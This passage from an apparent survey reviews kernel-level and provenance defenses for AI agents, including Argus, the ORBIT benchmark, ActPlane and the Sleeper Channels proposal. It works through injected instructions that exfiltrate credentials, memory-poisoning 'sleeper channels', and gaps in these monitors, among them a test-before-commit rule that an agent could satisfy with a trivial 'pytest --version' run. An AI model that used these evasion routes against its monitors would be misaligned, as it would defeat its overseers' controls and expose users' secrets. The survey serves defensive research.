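Argus waits for a verdict before it allows an operation that could affect anything beyond the agent's own work. These operations are sending data over the network, changing files outside the permitted folders, deleting files that existed before the session, and sending signals to other programs. The kernel pauses the process and cancels the system call before it takes effect. If Argus approves the operation, the kernel restarts the call. If Argus rejects it, or no verdict arrives in time, Argus kills the process. The agent can read files, start programs, and write in the working folder without waiting for a verdict.

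In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) show why the pause matters. They ran 340 attacks against AgentSentinel, an earlier system that kills a process after detecting a harmful event. Of these attacks, 24 did all their damage before AgentSentinel killed the process, and another 37 did part of it.

Argus kills only the offending process and any programs it started. The agent sees that its command failed and can try another way, so a single injected instruction doesn't make the whole task fail. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session, which limits how often an attacker can probe the rules. This suits the test agent, which carries out every action in a separate process. If an agent edited files from its main process, killing that process would end the session.

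### Taint that follows secrets

An administrator lists the sensitive files in advance, such as SSH keys, cloud credentials and the `.env` files where many projects keep passwords. Taint spreads from a sensitive file to any process that opens it for reading, then to the files that process opens for writing and the programs it starts. It also spreads through local sockets and pipes, which connect one program's output to another's input.

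A tainted process can send data without approval only to hosts named in the user's request. The auditor must approve its connections to hosts that only the administrator has permitted.

Flowsh and Tether also label untrusted data, but Argus doesn't, so nothing becomes tainted when the agent reads a stranger's web page. Argus relies on permissions to limit the page's influence, and the page can't add a file or a host to the permitted list. The agent can therefore read many web pages without losing any rights.

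The drawback is that after reading a malicious page, the agent can still do everything it was already allowed to do. In the Copilot case, the settings file was inside the project, so Argus would probably have let the agent change it. Argus would still have checked what the attacker's command did next, because it doesn't depend on Copilot's confirmations. But if a malicious page led the agent to alter a project's `Makefile`, the file would have no mark, and the user might later run it from an ordinary terminal.

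### A credential passed through a pipe

In the paper's main example, the user types "Fix the failing test in ~/proj". A file the agent reads contains an injected instruction to upload the user's Amazon cloud credential.

| Process | Operation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `python` | Read `src/test_app.py` | Allow, because the file isn't sensitive |
| `python` | Write `src/app.py` | Allow, because the file is in `~/proj` |
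| `pip` | Connect to `pypi.org` | Allow, because the administrator permits this host and `pip` is untainted |
| `cat` | Read `~/.aws/credentials` | Allow, and taint `cat` |
| `cat` and `curl` | Pass the credential through a pipe | Allow, and taint the pipe and `curl` |
| `curl` | Connect to an outside host | Hold, then kill `curl` |

No layer allows the final connection. The user's request doesn't name the host, the administrator hasn't permitted it, and the auditor finds that uploading a credential has nothing to do with fixing a test. The agent then continues with the test.

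The permissions alone would have stopped this attack, because Argus holds any connection to an unknown host, whether or not the process is tainted. Taint matters when the attacker picks a host that the administrator has permitted. The auditor then has to approve an upload that would otherwise go through immediately, so the credential's safety depends on a language model.

The published rules also leave a gap for hosts that the user names. Argus shortens a web address to its host and grants the right to send data there, even if the user only asked to read a page. If that page is on the attacker's server, an injected instruction could send the credential there, and the taint rule would allow it. The auditor reviews the credential read only after it has happened, so its verdict could come too late.

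### The ORBIT benchmark

Most earlier benchmarks simulate an agent's tools as simple functions, which gives a kernel monitor nothing to observe, so the researchers built ORBIT, where the agent runs real shell commands. It has 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. In most of the attacks, the malicious text is in something the agent retrieves, such as a web page, a local file, a log or a search result.

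Each successful attack leaves a distinctive trace, such as a particular file or network event. ORBIT checks for that trace and doesn't use Argus's own alerts, so an attack that Argus detects but fails to stop still counts as a success. The researchers ran each scenario five times with each of four models and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. By this strict standard, a defense that stops an attack in four runs out of five gets no credit.

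The published defense success rates with Argus range from 61.1% to 100% and average 74.1%. Most of the overall rates leave out 15 attacks on the monitor itself, but the 61.1% for GPT-5.1 includes them. No attack in the benchmark disabled Argus. The attack counts below come from the paper's detailed results and leave out those 15 attacks for every model.

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | Published defense success | Harmless scenarios flagged | Tasks completed without and with Argus |
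|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 108 of 111 | 49 of 111 | 61.1% | 0 of 43 | 98.4%, 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 111 | 31 of 111 | 72.1% | 2 of 43 | 100.0%, 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 of 111 | 0 of 111 | 100.0% | 0 of 43 | 96.8%, 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 of 111 | 41 of 111 | 63.1% | 12 of 43 | 98.4%, 97.6% |

Without the attacks on the monitor, the defense success rate for GPT-5.1 is 55.9%. The completion rates seem to come from the attack runs, although the paper's conclusion attributes them to harmless runs. In either case, Argus rarely keeps the agent from finishing its task, because the agent usually loses only one command when Argus intervenes.

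With GLM-5.2, Argus raised 12 false alarms (27.9%), including one on each of the five harmless web tasks. Yet 12 of the 15 web attacks on that model still succeeded with Argus on, compared with 13 without it.

The researchers also compared Argus with other defenses, using GPT-5.1. CaMeL, which has the model write its plan before it reads any outside data, stopped 54.8% of the 126 attacks and completed 77.0% of the tasks. Argus stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. Argus stopped only eight more attacks than CaMeL, which could be chance, but it completed clearly more tasks. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers adapted CaMeL to an agent that works through a shell, so CaMeL's low completion rate may be partly due to the adaptation.

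### What the models refused on their own

ORBIT counts an attack as stopped if it leaves no trace, even if the model ignored the injected instruction. The 100% for Claude Opus 4.7 is therefore mostly due to the model itself, which resisted 102 of the 111 attacks without Argus. That left only nine for Argus to stop.

A fairer measure is the share of otherwise successful attacks that Argus prevented. Across the four models, Argus halved the number of successful attacks, from 242 to 121. It prevented 55% of them for GPT-5.1, 50% for Sonnet 4.6, 35% for GLM-5.2 and all nine for Opus 4.7.

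The same problem affects the results for individual attack types. The paper cites command execution as one of Argus's strengths because three of the four models reach 100% there. But two of these, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, resisted all 15 of those attacks without Argus. The best evidence for Argus comes from GPT-5.1, where successful attacks fell from 15 to zero.

With GPT-5.1, Argus prevented only one of 15 attacks when the malicious text was part of the user's own task. Argus isn't designed to handle this case, since it trusts whatever the user types. The result still matters for anyone who pastes outside text into a prompt.

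Newer models refuse more attacks. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that an automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 in coding tests, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. With such a model, very few attacks from a fixed set would be left for Argus to stop. But the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them, so a persistent attacker could still get past the model and leave attacks for Argus to stop.

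ORBIT has only six scenarios with attacks designed to get around Argus's connection rules. With Argus on, three of the six succeeded against every model except Opus 4.7, which was no better than without Argus.

### Web pages, files and search results

Argus did worst when the malicious text came from a web page, a local file or a search result. Across these three types, 133 of 135 attacks on GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 succeeded without Argus, and 88 succeeded with it. According to the paper, this is because these attacks use file reads, searches and web requests, which are also part of legitimate work.

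Some of these attacks may not break any rule, because the agent is allowed to read ordinary files and write anywhere in its working folder. An injected instruction that does only this needs no approval. In other cases, the auditor has to decide and may have too little information. The paper doesn't give the number of failures from each cause.

Network connections are especially hard to judge. Joos and Pradel point out that, at the kernel level, installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as an encrypted connection to some address. Argus can usually match the address to a host name. But the auditor sees the full URL and the data being sent only if they appear in the command's arguments, and they may not appear there if a script makes the request.

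AgentBouncer avoids this by routing web traffic through a proxy that shows its model the full address and contents. That model approved the connection to the attacker in two of 100 network attacks, while AgentSentinel's auditor, which lacked this information, approved it in 32. A similar proxy might help Argus, but it would also expose Argus's auditor to the attacker's text.

The user's request can also be too vague to settle the question. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents an unrelated system with the same name, describes a user who asks an agent to "pay my latest electricity bill". The amount and the account number are in the bill, so the agent has to get them from text that the user didn't write. An attacker can add a note to the bill requesting a second payment for a service charge. The auditor in the kernel-level Argus is given the request but not the bill, so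 it can't check which payment the bill supports.

Weng and colleagues' system does examine the bill. It labels each passage as benign or anomalous and allows an action only if the benign passages support it. On a benchmark of 320 attacks hidden in relevant material, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, while the agent completed 87.5% of harmless tasks. But it works only if a model correctly labels the passages, including those the attacker wrote.

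### Reliance on the auditor

The auditor is GPT-4.1 mini, a much weaker model than the agents it supervises. The researchers don't assume it is always correct. Argus stores each verdict and reuses it for the rest of the session when the same kind of operation has the same target and the process has the same taint. One wrong approval can therefore leak a credential and allow later uploads to the same host.

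The paper doesn't report how often the auditor is wrong. The researchers describe a way to vary the auditor's confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, but give no results. They also didn't test Argus without the auditor or without taint tracking. The ORBIT results therefore show how well the whole system works, but not how much of its success comes from taint tracking.

Removing the auditor would probably make Argus much less useful. When Joos and Pradel ran AgentBouncer without its model and denied everything not explicitly permitted, no attack succeeded, but the share of completed programming tasks fell from 72.9% to 8.2%. The drop would probably be smaller for Argus, because its fixed rules let the agent edit files in its working folder and AgentBouncer's don't. But without the auditor, the agent could contact only hosts that the user or the administrator had listed.

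The auditor also adds delay, because a held process has to wait for a model's answer. The paper calls Argus's overhead "operationally invisible", but the only delay it measures is Argus's 21-millisecond startup time. AgentBouncer made about eight model calls per task, each taking 3.3 seconds, and the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60. Argus may need fewer calls, but the paper doesn't report how many it makes.

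### Taint for the rest of the session

Because taint lasts for the whole session, a test run that reads `.env` can taint the agent and all its later commands, even if the output contains no secrets. The consequences are milder than in Tether, where an agent that has seen sensitive data can't upload anything to an outside host. In Argus, a tainted agent can still edit its working folder and contact the hosts the user named. But every connection to a package registry needs the auditor's approval, and the auditor has reason to be suspicious because the record shows that the agent accessed a secret. Argus can reuse a verdict for the same host, which saves some time. The paper describes no way to remove the taint before the session ends.

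*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that needs no auditor. Before each task, a person decides which listed files the agent may use and can mark some *no egress*. The agent may read a marked file, but the kernel then blocks network access for the agent and any program that receives the data. Cui, Gu and colleagues accept that this over-taints. They argue that only a separate, trusted mechanism should be able to remove the mark, since an agent that could declare its own data safe could bypass the block. This protection is more predictable than Argus's, but someone has to approve a list for every task.

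### Programs outside the agent's process tree

Argus follows the agent's main process and its descendants, and ignores all other processes. Suppose the agent copies a credential into a file, and a scheduled job that the user set up months ago reads the file and uploads it. Argus doesn't check the upload because the job isn't a descendant of the agent. Argus also loses track of where data came from when two agents exchange it through a shared folder, because each copy of Argus follows only its own agent. The researchers suggest that the copies could share records of where data came from, but a compromised agent must not be able to use this sharing to gain rights.

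Another kernel monitor, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), can follow a file to an unrelated program. In one test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an independent program read the file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. Agent-Warden marked that program too. It recorded the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration and slowed the test workload by at most 3.5%. However, it can only record what happens, not block it. It keeps its marks in memory, so they disappear when the computer restarts and sometimes when it runs short of memory.

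## ActPlane, which enforces rules about the order in which commands run

Flowsh, Tether and Argus all track data. Developers also give their agents rules about order, such as running the tests before committing a change. ActPlane, published in June 2026, works inside the Linux kernel and enforces rules about both data flow and order. Its main purpose is to make agents follow a project's own rules, but the same rules could also restrict an agent that has followed a planted instruction.

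### What instruction files ask for

The researchers collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects, where a policy is one thing that a file such as `AGENTS.md` tells the agent to do or avoid. The researchers judged that an operating system could enforce 607 of them (45%), because these concern which programs run, which files change or which servers a program contacts. Most of the others concern things like code style or tone.

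About 16% of the 1,361 policies depend on the order of events or on where data came from. That is only three or four per project on average, but 81% of the projects have at least one. A tool that can't enforce such policies will therefore miss at least one policy in most projects, even if it can enforce most policies overall. The counts depend partly on language models, since two model-based agents cross-checked every policy and people reviewed only 100.

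ActPlane cannot tell from a single event whether a policy of this kind has been broken. The command `git commit` has the same text whether or not the tests have run, just as the two uploads in *Tether*'s example were identical. The edit and the test run are also harmless on their own. ActPlane therefore keeps a small record of what has happened and updates it with each relevant event.

A monitor that only watches a program run cannot enforce some rules about order. "Run the tests before committing" has a definite moment of violation, the commit, but "always run the tests after an edit" has none because the agent might still run them later. *Tether* cites Fred Schneider's 2000 result that such monitors can enforce only the first type of rule. The usual solution is to tie the obligation to a later step. *MENTOR* (2026), which checks the order of an agent's tool calls, can require the agent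 to meet its obligations before it finishes.

### Sources, targets, effects and conditions

An ActPlane rule names a source, a target operation and an effect, and it can include a condition. This version of the testing rule adapts one of the paper's examples to a Python project:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "src/**"
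  because "Run the tests again, then commit."
```

The first line gives the label AGENT to Claude Code's process when it starts, and every program it launches inherits the label. The rule therefore doesn't apply to a developer who commits from an ordinary terminal. The target is any attempt to start `git` with the argument `commit`.

Rules have three possible effects. *Block* refuses an operation before it happens, and the agent can try something else. *Kill* ends the process just after the operation. *Notify* lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent the text after `because`.

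Kill works for the commit because it takes effect after `git` launches but before the commit happens. It would be a poor choice for preventing a file deletion, because the file is gone by the time the process ends. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes BPFence, a related system whose policy language distinguishes events that a monitor can stop from events it can only observe. BPFence checks this distinction before it turns a policy into kernel code.

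With `after` alone, the condition following `unless` would stay true once the tests had run, so one test run in the morning would permit commits all day. The `since` part makes the condition false again whenever something writes to a file in `src`. The `exits 0` part excludes failed test runs, because programs conventionally return zero only on success.

### The same four events in two orders

Suppose an agent edits a file twice, runs the tests once, and commits. The tests pass.

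| Step | Tests before the last edit | Gate | Tests after the last edit | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit `src/app.py` | Closed | Edit `src/app.py` | Closed |
| 2 | Run `pytest` | Open | Edit `src/app.py` again | Closed |
| 3 | Edit `src/app.py` again | Closed | Run `pytest` | Open |
| 4 | `git commit` | ActPlane kills `git` | `git commit` | ActPlane allows it |

Both sequences contain the same events, so a rule that only checked whether the tests had run would allow both commits. In the first sequence, the tests never ran on the code that the agent tried to commit.

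The rule checks only that a program called `pytest` ran and succeeded, not that it tested the code. An agent that wants to commit could satisfy the rule by running `pytest --version` or one easy test, since both exit with zero. An edit made while the tests are running might also be committed untested, because the rule allows commits once the tests finish. The rule therefore protects well against forgetting to run the tests, but not against an agent that is trying to get around it.

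Flowsh also takes order into account when it checks a network request against what the same command has already read. ActPlane's conditions connect separate commands that may be far apart in a session.

### Keeping a secrets file off the network

ActPlane uses the same language for rules about data. A rule to keep the passwords in a project's `.env` file on the computer could look like this:

```
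source SECRET = file "**/.env"
rule keep-secrets-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "This process has read data from a secrets file."
```

Suppose a script copies a password from `.env` into `settings.json`, and the agent then uploads two files with separate `curl` commands.

| Event | Label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The script reads `.env` | The script has SECRET | Allow |
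| The script writes `settings.json` | `settings.json` has SECRET | Allow |
| The first `curl` connects to upload `README.md` | The first `curl` has no SECRET label | Allow |
| The second `curl` reads `settings.json` | The second `curl` has SECRET | Allow |
| The second `curl` tries to connect | No change | Block |

As in Tether, one rule is enough no matter how many files the password passes through. Like other system-call monitors, ActPlane would block the second upload even if the script had read `.env` but copied nothing from it.

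The rule is too strict for practical use. If the agent opens `.env` with its own file tool, the agent's process gets the label, and the rule then blocks any new connection to the company that runs the model. The user would have to exempt that company's address and accept that the passwords in the file may be sent there.

It is also too weak, because it applies only when a program connects. A program could connect, then read `.env` and send the contents over the open connection. Cui and colleagues, who built the rival system ContractWarden, found that the version of ActPlane they tested did not check when a program sent data. ContractWarden checks both when a program creates a connection and whenever it sends data.

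A project could write a rule against planted code in the same way. The rule would treat a download site as the source of a label and block any process with that label from changing Git hooks. This would resemble Flowsh's integrity policy, but someone would have to write the rule and choose the sites.

### Labels and rules that accumulate

ActPlane stores the labels of each process or file as 64 bits, one for each possible label. If AGENT is 01 and SECRET is 10, a process with both labels has 11. When data flows from one object to another, ActPlane combines their bits with a logical OR, which can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse. Ordinary activity therefore only adds labels, so a program can't remove a secret's label by copying the secret. The OR implements the join from Denning's theory, and the kernel can compute it in one step.

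The drawback is over-tainting in long sessions. Whoever wrote a rule can clear its labels, and the paper also suggests starting a fresh subprocess, which clears inherited labels. The second remedy is hard to reconcile with the principle that a child process inherits its parent's labels. It is safe only if an agent can't use it to remove a label that someone else imposed.

An agent can add rules while it works. ActPlane groups processes into *domains*, and each domain inherits all of its parent's rules and can add its own. An agent that delegates part of a task can limit its helper to one folder, but neither of them can remove or loosen an inherited rule. A checker in the kernel examines each addition and rejects even indirect attempts to loosen an inherited rule, such as creating a label that would satisfy the rule's `unless` condition. These live updates do not yet cover conditions about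 order.

This arrangement addresses the weakness in the Copilot case, where the agent could edit the settings that controlled its own confirmations. It also limits the harm from a planted `AGENTS.md`, because any rules an agent made from the file could obstruct its work but couldn't give it more rights.

If a restart erases ActPlane's records, losing a label is more serious than losing the record that a condition was met. If the record of a test run disappears, the gate closes and the agent only has to run the tests again. But the agent can upload `settings.json` once the file loses its SECRET label. The original `.env` is still protected because its name matches the source pattern.

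### Rules about the order of tool calls

Amazon's Dogwood enforces rules about the order of tool calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains how to use it at a gateway between an agent and its tools. In its example, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the previous hour. Dogwood's `since within` operator tests whether a condition has been true since an earlier event, much like ActPlane's `since`.

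The gateway's history covers one session, and the calling software supplies the session's ID. This is fairly safe for the share sale, because a new session contains no approval and the gateway refuses the sale. A limit on the number of calls is weaker because, as AWS warns, a new session starts a new count.

A gateway also has information only about the calls that pass through it. *Introducing Prempti* (CNCF, 2026) describes the same limit in Prempti, a filter for coding agents. Prempti receives the command that starts a program but no information about what the program does. ActPlane's main test measures how much this limit matters.

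### Direct, script and hidden violations

The researchers chose 38 rules from 15 of the projects. Of these, 20 concern a single event and 18 depend on several. For each rule, a coding agent wrote five *traces*, which are realistic records of an agent at work. Two of the five obey the rule but come close to breaking it. The other three break it in different ways:

- In a *direct* violation, the forbidden action is in the tool call itself, such as a command to delete a protected file.
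- In a *script* violation, the agent writes a script that deletes the file and then runs the script.
- In a *hidden* violation, the deletion is inside another file that runs from a harmless-looking command, such as `make clean`.

This produced 76 compliant traces and 114 violations. The researchers replayed each one with a live agent, which could then take up to five more steps. They counted a violation as correctly handled if the system intervened and the agent responded appropriately, and a compliant trace as correctly handled if the system did not intervene.

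The ActPlane paper compares its system with three alternatives: a language model that judges each tool call, text patterns like those in Claude Code and Codex, and FIDES, which labels tool results. It also tests ActPlane without its explanatory messages.

| System | Violations handled correctly | Compliant traces left alone | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that judges tool calls | 44 of 114 | 48 of 76 | 48.4% |
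| Text patterns | 38 of 114 | 48 of 76 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 of 114 | 52 of 76 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 of 114 | 75 of 76 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 of 114 | 58 of 76 | 75.8% |

A system that never intervened would get all 76 compliant traces right and score 40%. The three tool-level systems did little better on this measure. They detected only 34–40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77.2%.

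The difference comes mostly from indirect violations. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-level ones fell to near zero on indirect ones, as one would expect when the forbidden action never appears in the tool call. ActPlane can still detect the action when the program that `make` started calls the kernel to delete the file. Rules that depend on several events widened the gap further, because the tool-level systems kept no lasting record of the order of events.

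FIDES is designed for untrusted and confidential data passing through known tools, but here it had to enforce rules in a shell, such as testing before a commit. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how well it does its intended job. The comparison does support the narrower point that labels on tool calls can't account for what a script does.

### The effect of an explanation

The two versions of ActPlane detected similar shares of violations, 77.2% with explanations and 75.4% without. But the agent complied after 97.7% of detections when it received an explanation, and after only 31.4% when it received a generic refusal. An agent that gets only "permission denied" may look for another way to commit because it doesn't know, for example, that it must run the tests again.

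The 97.7% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, under the researchers' definition of success, it partly measures whether the agent received a notice. A language model judged every outcome. For indirect violations, it was instructed to count a visible notice as a success if the notice identified the violation, so that the agent knew about it and might try to comply. The agent didn't have to finish the task. This definition puts a system that sends no explanations at a disadvantage, whatever its agent does next.

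Sending explanations also made ActPlane interfere with more compliant traces, 18 compared with only one when it didn't send them. This is probably because most of its rules only notify the agent, so a mistaken rule has no visible effect if the agent never receives the message.

Qwen3.6-27B served as the tested agent, the filter and the judge. When DeepSeek-Pro V4 replaced it in all three roles, ActPlane scored 77.4% and again came first. The researchers also reviewed 50 random cases and those the judge had flagged as uncertain, and agreed with the judge every time. The ranking is probably right, but a review by ActPlane's own designers is weak support for the exact percentages.

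### Rules that a model wrote

A language model turned sentences in `AGENTS.md` into rules. ActPlane accepted its rules for all 607 enforceable policies, though two of the policies needed a second attempt. The translation cost about three cents per policy. About two thirds of the resulting clauses notify, which amounts to a reminder, while 29% block and 5% kill.

A rule that ActPlane accepts can still be wrong. In the benchmark, rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 false alarms, which affected almost a quarter of the compliant traces. Rules that were too narrow missed violations. After the model received evidence from the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to handle, it revised its rules once, and the new rules handled 26 of them. The researchers tested the revised rules on the same traces the model had used to revise them, and they report no test of whether these rules caused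 more false alarms.

False alarms matter more for rules that block or kill. Kim and colleagues note that the ActPlane paper describes no way for a user to approve an exception, so a mistaken rule stops the work until somebody changes it.

The researchers also tested ActPlane on complete coding tasks from a benchmark called OctoBench, using the 21 of its 217 tasks that contain a suitable rule. Compared with an agent with no enforcement, scores for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points and scores for compliance rose by 2.8. It is odd that compliance, which ActPlane is meant to improve, rose less, but with so few tasks, neither change is strong evidence.

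### The safety tasks

OpenAgentSafety has 361 tasks that lead an agent towards an unsafe act, such as sending out credentials or altering financial records. Before each task, a model read the task description and wrote rules, without access to the scoring program or earlier runs. The agent couldn't weaken these rules.

ActPlane stopped the unsafe act in 78 (74%) of the 106 tasks that ended unsafely without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that ended safely without it, usually because a harmless action resembled a forbidden one. The 74% excludes 58 tasks for which the model wrote no rule, most of which were safe anyway.

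The 28 failures were of three kinds. In some, the harm was a chat message, which involves no suspicious system call. In others, the agent wrote harmful text into a file it was allowed to change. In the rest, the agent acted inside another service, for example by changing a database. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these actions but could not detect them.

This evaluation is easier than defending against a planted file. The task descriptions ask for the unsafe actions and often name the files or commands involved, so the model that writes the rules can infer what to forbid. When a user asks an agent to fix a test and the danger is in a web page that the agent reads later, the request contains no such hint. The result shows that ActPlane can enforce a suitable rule once it has one, but not that a model could write that rule before an injection arrives.

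### Overhead and outside tests

With 32 rules active, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a Linux kernel build by 6.5%. The overhead stayed below 8.4% with 100 rules. No rule took effect in these tests, so the figures don't include the time an agent spends responding to a rule's message.

Cui and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns, of 33–61% in a virtual machine and 137–179% on a physical computer. Their programs did almost nothing except open, read and close files up to a million times. These results are compatible with the smaller slowdowns. With 100 rules, ActPlane increased the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds. That is a large increase for a program that only opens files, but negligible compared with the seconds an agent spends waiting for its model. A developer would be more likely to notice the delay in a large build than in an ordinary agent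 session.

Outside tests of ActPlane's coverage are less favorable. Cui and colleagues checked 19 security properties, and ActPlane fully passed nine. Apart from the missing check on sending, it didn't pass labels between programs that communicate through a local socket, and it could leave an empty file behind when it blocked a program from creating one. Cui and colleagues drew these properties from ContractWarden's own aims and tested each only once on ActPlane, and none concerned rules about order. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) found that ActPlane checked seven of their 15 test actions and failed to load on two other Linux kernels they tried.

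## Sleeper Channels, a proposal for provenance in always-on agents

Unlike a coding agent, which usually stops when its task is done, an always-on agent such as OpenClaw or Hermes Agent keeps running on its owner's computer. It takes messages from several apps, writes its own skills and schedules jobs. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, May 2026) proposes tagging everything such an agent stores or reads and checking the tags before it acts. Maloyan and Namiot provide a specification and a partial reference implementation, but they do not claim to have deployed the system or measured how well the defense works.

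### Text that outlasts its source

In the paper's fictional example, a member of a Telegram group asks Alice's agent to install a "morning news" skill, and the skill works. Three weeks later, Alice asks by email for a tax summary. The agent answers and also forwards the last fifty messages in her inbox to an address she has never seen.

In what Maloyan and Namiot call a *sleeper channel*, outside text enters by one route, stays in a memory, skill, file or scheduled job, and causes an action later, when the attacker is no longer involved. The instruction files planted in the public incidents also persisted on disk, but in a sleeper channel the agent may write the stored item itself, in its own words. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) notes that the memory, configuration and audit-log files of such agents have no integrity checks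 or access control.

Stored instructions seem to keep working across later sessions. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to plant instructions in the memory of agents built on five models, then started five new sessions, each with a related request. With Alibaba's Qwen3, the agent saved the instruction in 67% of 36 cases and acted on it in 39–47% of cases in each later session. With GPT-5.4, both figures stayed at 8%. In real use, the instruction would take effect less often because most requests would be unrelated to it.

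### Source tags and what carries them

A source tag has three parts: the channel through which something arrived, the principal (the person or service that sent it) and the device. The owner decides which pairs of principal and device to trust. Trusting a whole channel would be too broad, because a chat app the owner uses every day also delivers strangers' messages. The paper follows OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* in treating every incoming channel as untrusted except the owner's paired direct messages.

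Tags have to cover everything the software can show the model:

- **Stored items:** memories, skills, plugins, tool descriptions, configuration, contacts, the clipboard, and files outside a scratch folder.
- **Temporary items:** the standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, tool results, plans, and summaries that replace old parts of the conversation.
- **The model's own output:** the text of each tool call and its arguments.

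An item made from others inherits all their tags. If τ(b) is the set of tags that b received on arrival and Π(b) is the set of all sources that contributed to it, then an item made from b₁ to bₙ has

Π = the union of τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ) over all the inputs.

This applies Denning's join to sets of sources, so a summary of two emails carries both senders' tags, however the agent words it. A tool call's text inherits the tags of everything that has been in the context since the session began.

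Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, shows why summaries matter for defenses that judge a memory by its wording or by links inferred from the wording. A model checker finds a three-step way around such defenses: the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it, and acts on the paraphrase.

### The three stages

The first stage, D1, shows the tags to the model and asks it to refuse actions based on untrusted sources. OpenClaw already does something similar by putting outside content between markers with a security warning. Maloyan and Namiot tested that warning 20 times on one unnamed model, using a stored note from an attacker's email. The model followed the note 19 times. This is weak evidence about warnings in general, because the model was also following its owner's request to set up what the email described, and the paper reports no comparison without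 the warning.

Larger tests of trust labels had mixed results. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, ran six models as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items per model. Showing a trust label on each memory cut the attacks' success rate to 0–1% for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and from 93% to 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. Xu and colleagues put an "untrusted" marker around stored memory and task files. The three models they tested saved fewer planted instructions, but the marker rarely stopped them from acting on instructions already in storage. Their marker covered the whole file, including the user's own notes, so models couldn't use it to tell those notes from planted instructions. That may explain part of the difference in results, although the two papers also tested different models.

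The second stage, D2, moves the decision out of the model. The software around the model has ten checkpoints, which the paper calls *hooks*. Five record tags when an item arrives or when the agent saves, retrieves, creates or loads one. The other five are gates, which check the tags before the agent calls a tool, runs a shell command, writes a file, changes the schedule or sends anything out. A gate allows an action only if every tag on its inputs is trusted or the owner has approved that exact action. If an input has no known origin, the gate blocks the action.

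*ZoneClaw* (2026) tested OpenClaw-style agents, and its results support using a gate as well as tags. When the system recorded sources but copied every observation into trusted memory, nearly all the planted text that the agent had kept ended up there, in 29 or 30 of 30 trials. When a gate decided what to admit, none of it did.

The third stage, D3, adds a signed list of permitted actions to each skill, so that a skill can't expand its own permissions unnoticed. A skill may do up to two of these three things without explicit approval: communicate externally, change stored state, or process untrusted content.

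### A scheduled job that began as an email

The paper's main example involves an email with a tip about a "daily health-check". The table shortens each tag to its channel and principal.

| Event | Tags on the result |
|---|---|
| The email arrives | (email, stranger) |
| The agent saves a summary in memory | (email, stranger) |
| Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check | (direct message, owner) |
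| The agent retrieves the note and writes a tool call to schedule the job | (email, stranger), (direct message, owner) |
| The gate checks the tool call | One source is untrusted, so the gate refuses |

OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but that rule doesn't help here because the request does come from the owner. The stranger supplied the job's details, including the address it would report to. OpenClaw's approval prompts for shell commands depend on the command, not on who supplied its data. With tags, the software can show the owner that a stranger's email influenced the job.

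### The soundness theorem

The theorem about D2 states that if seven conditions hold, then for every action the gate allows, either all the contributing sources are trusted or a trusted owner has issued an unexpired, unused approval for exactly that action. The hooks tag every source, and combining items never drops a tag, so an untrusted source's tag always reaches the gate, and the action then needs an approval. The proof is a sketch on paper and, unlike Tether's proofs, has not been checked by a computer.

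| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Every read or write of a tagged item passes through a hook | A skill can act through a route where no gate exists |
| Tags come from the authenticated source, and the model can't edit them | A stranger's text can pass as the owner's |
| The list of inputs to an action is complete, or the gate refuses | A missing input hides an untrusted source |
| Approvals arrive only through a separate, hardware-protected channel that the model can't use | The agent can submit its own approval |
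| The software verifies who signed each approval | An attacker can forge one |
| The record of used approvals is permanent, and each approval has a unique number | One approval can authorize the same action twice |
| The fingerprint that ties an approval to an action is consistent and unique in practice | An approval for one action can fit another |

Failures in the hooks, the tags or the list of inputs are the most serious, because the gate may then find only trusted sources and allow the action without asking anyone. The conditions on approvals matter only when somebody presents a false or reused approval. Maloyan and Namiot accept that hooks alone can't catch a skill that calls the operating system directly, so they require a sandbox around the agent.

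Even when all seven conditions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an action is harmless. As with Argus, a stranger's message that Alice pastes into her own request counts as hers. The tags also cover only integrity, so an agent with nothing but trusted text in its context could still send her tax records to the wrong person.

### What the code covers

The reference implementation includes the gate's decision rule and an adapter for scheduled jobs, which uses stand-ins for OpenClaw's functions. The adapter has five of the ten hooks but lacks those for skills, shell commands, file writes and outgoing messages, so it doesn't cover the attack on Alice. Of the 42 tests, 13 check only that OpenClaw's source code still contains the lines the paper cites.

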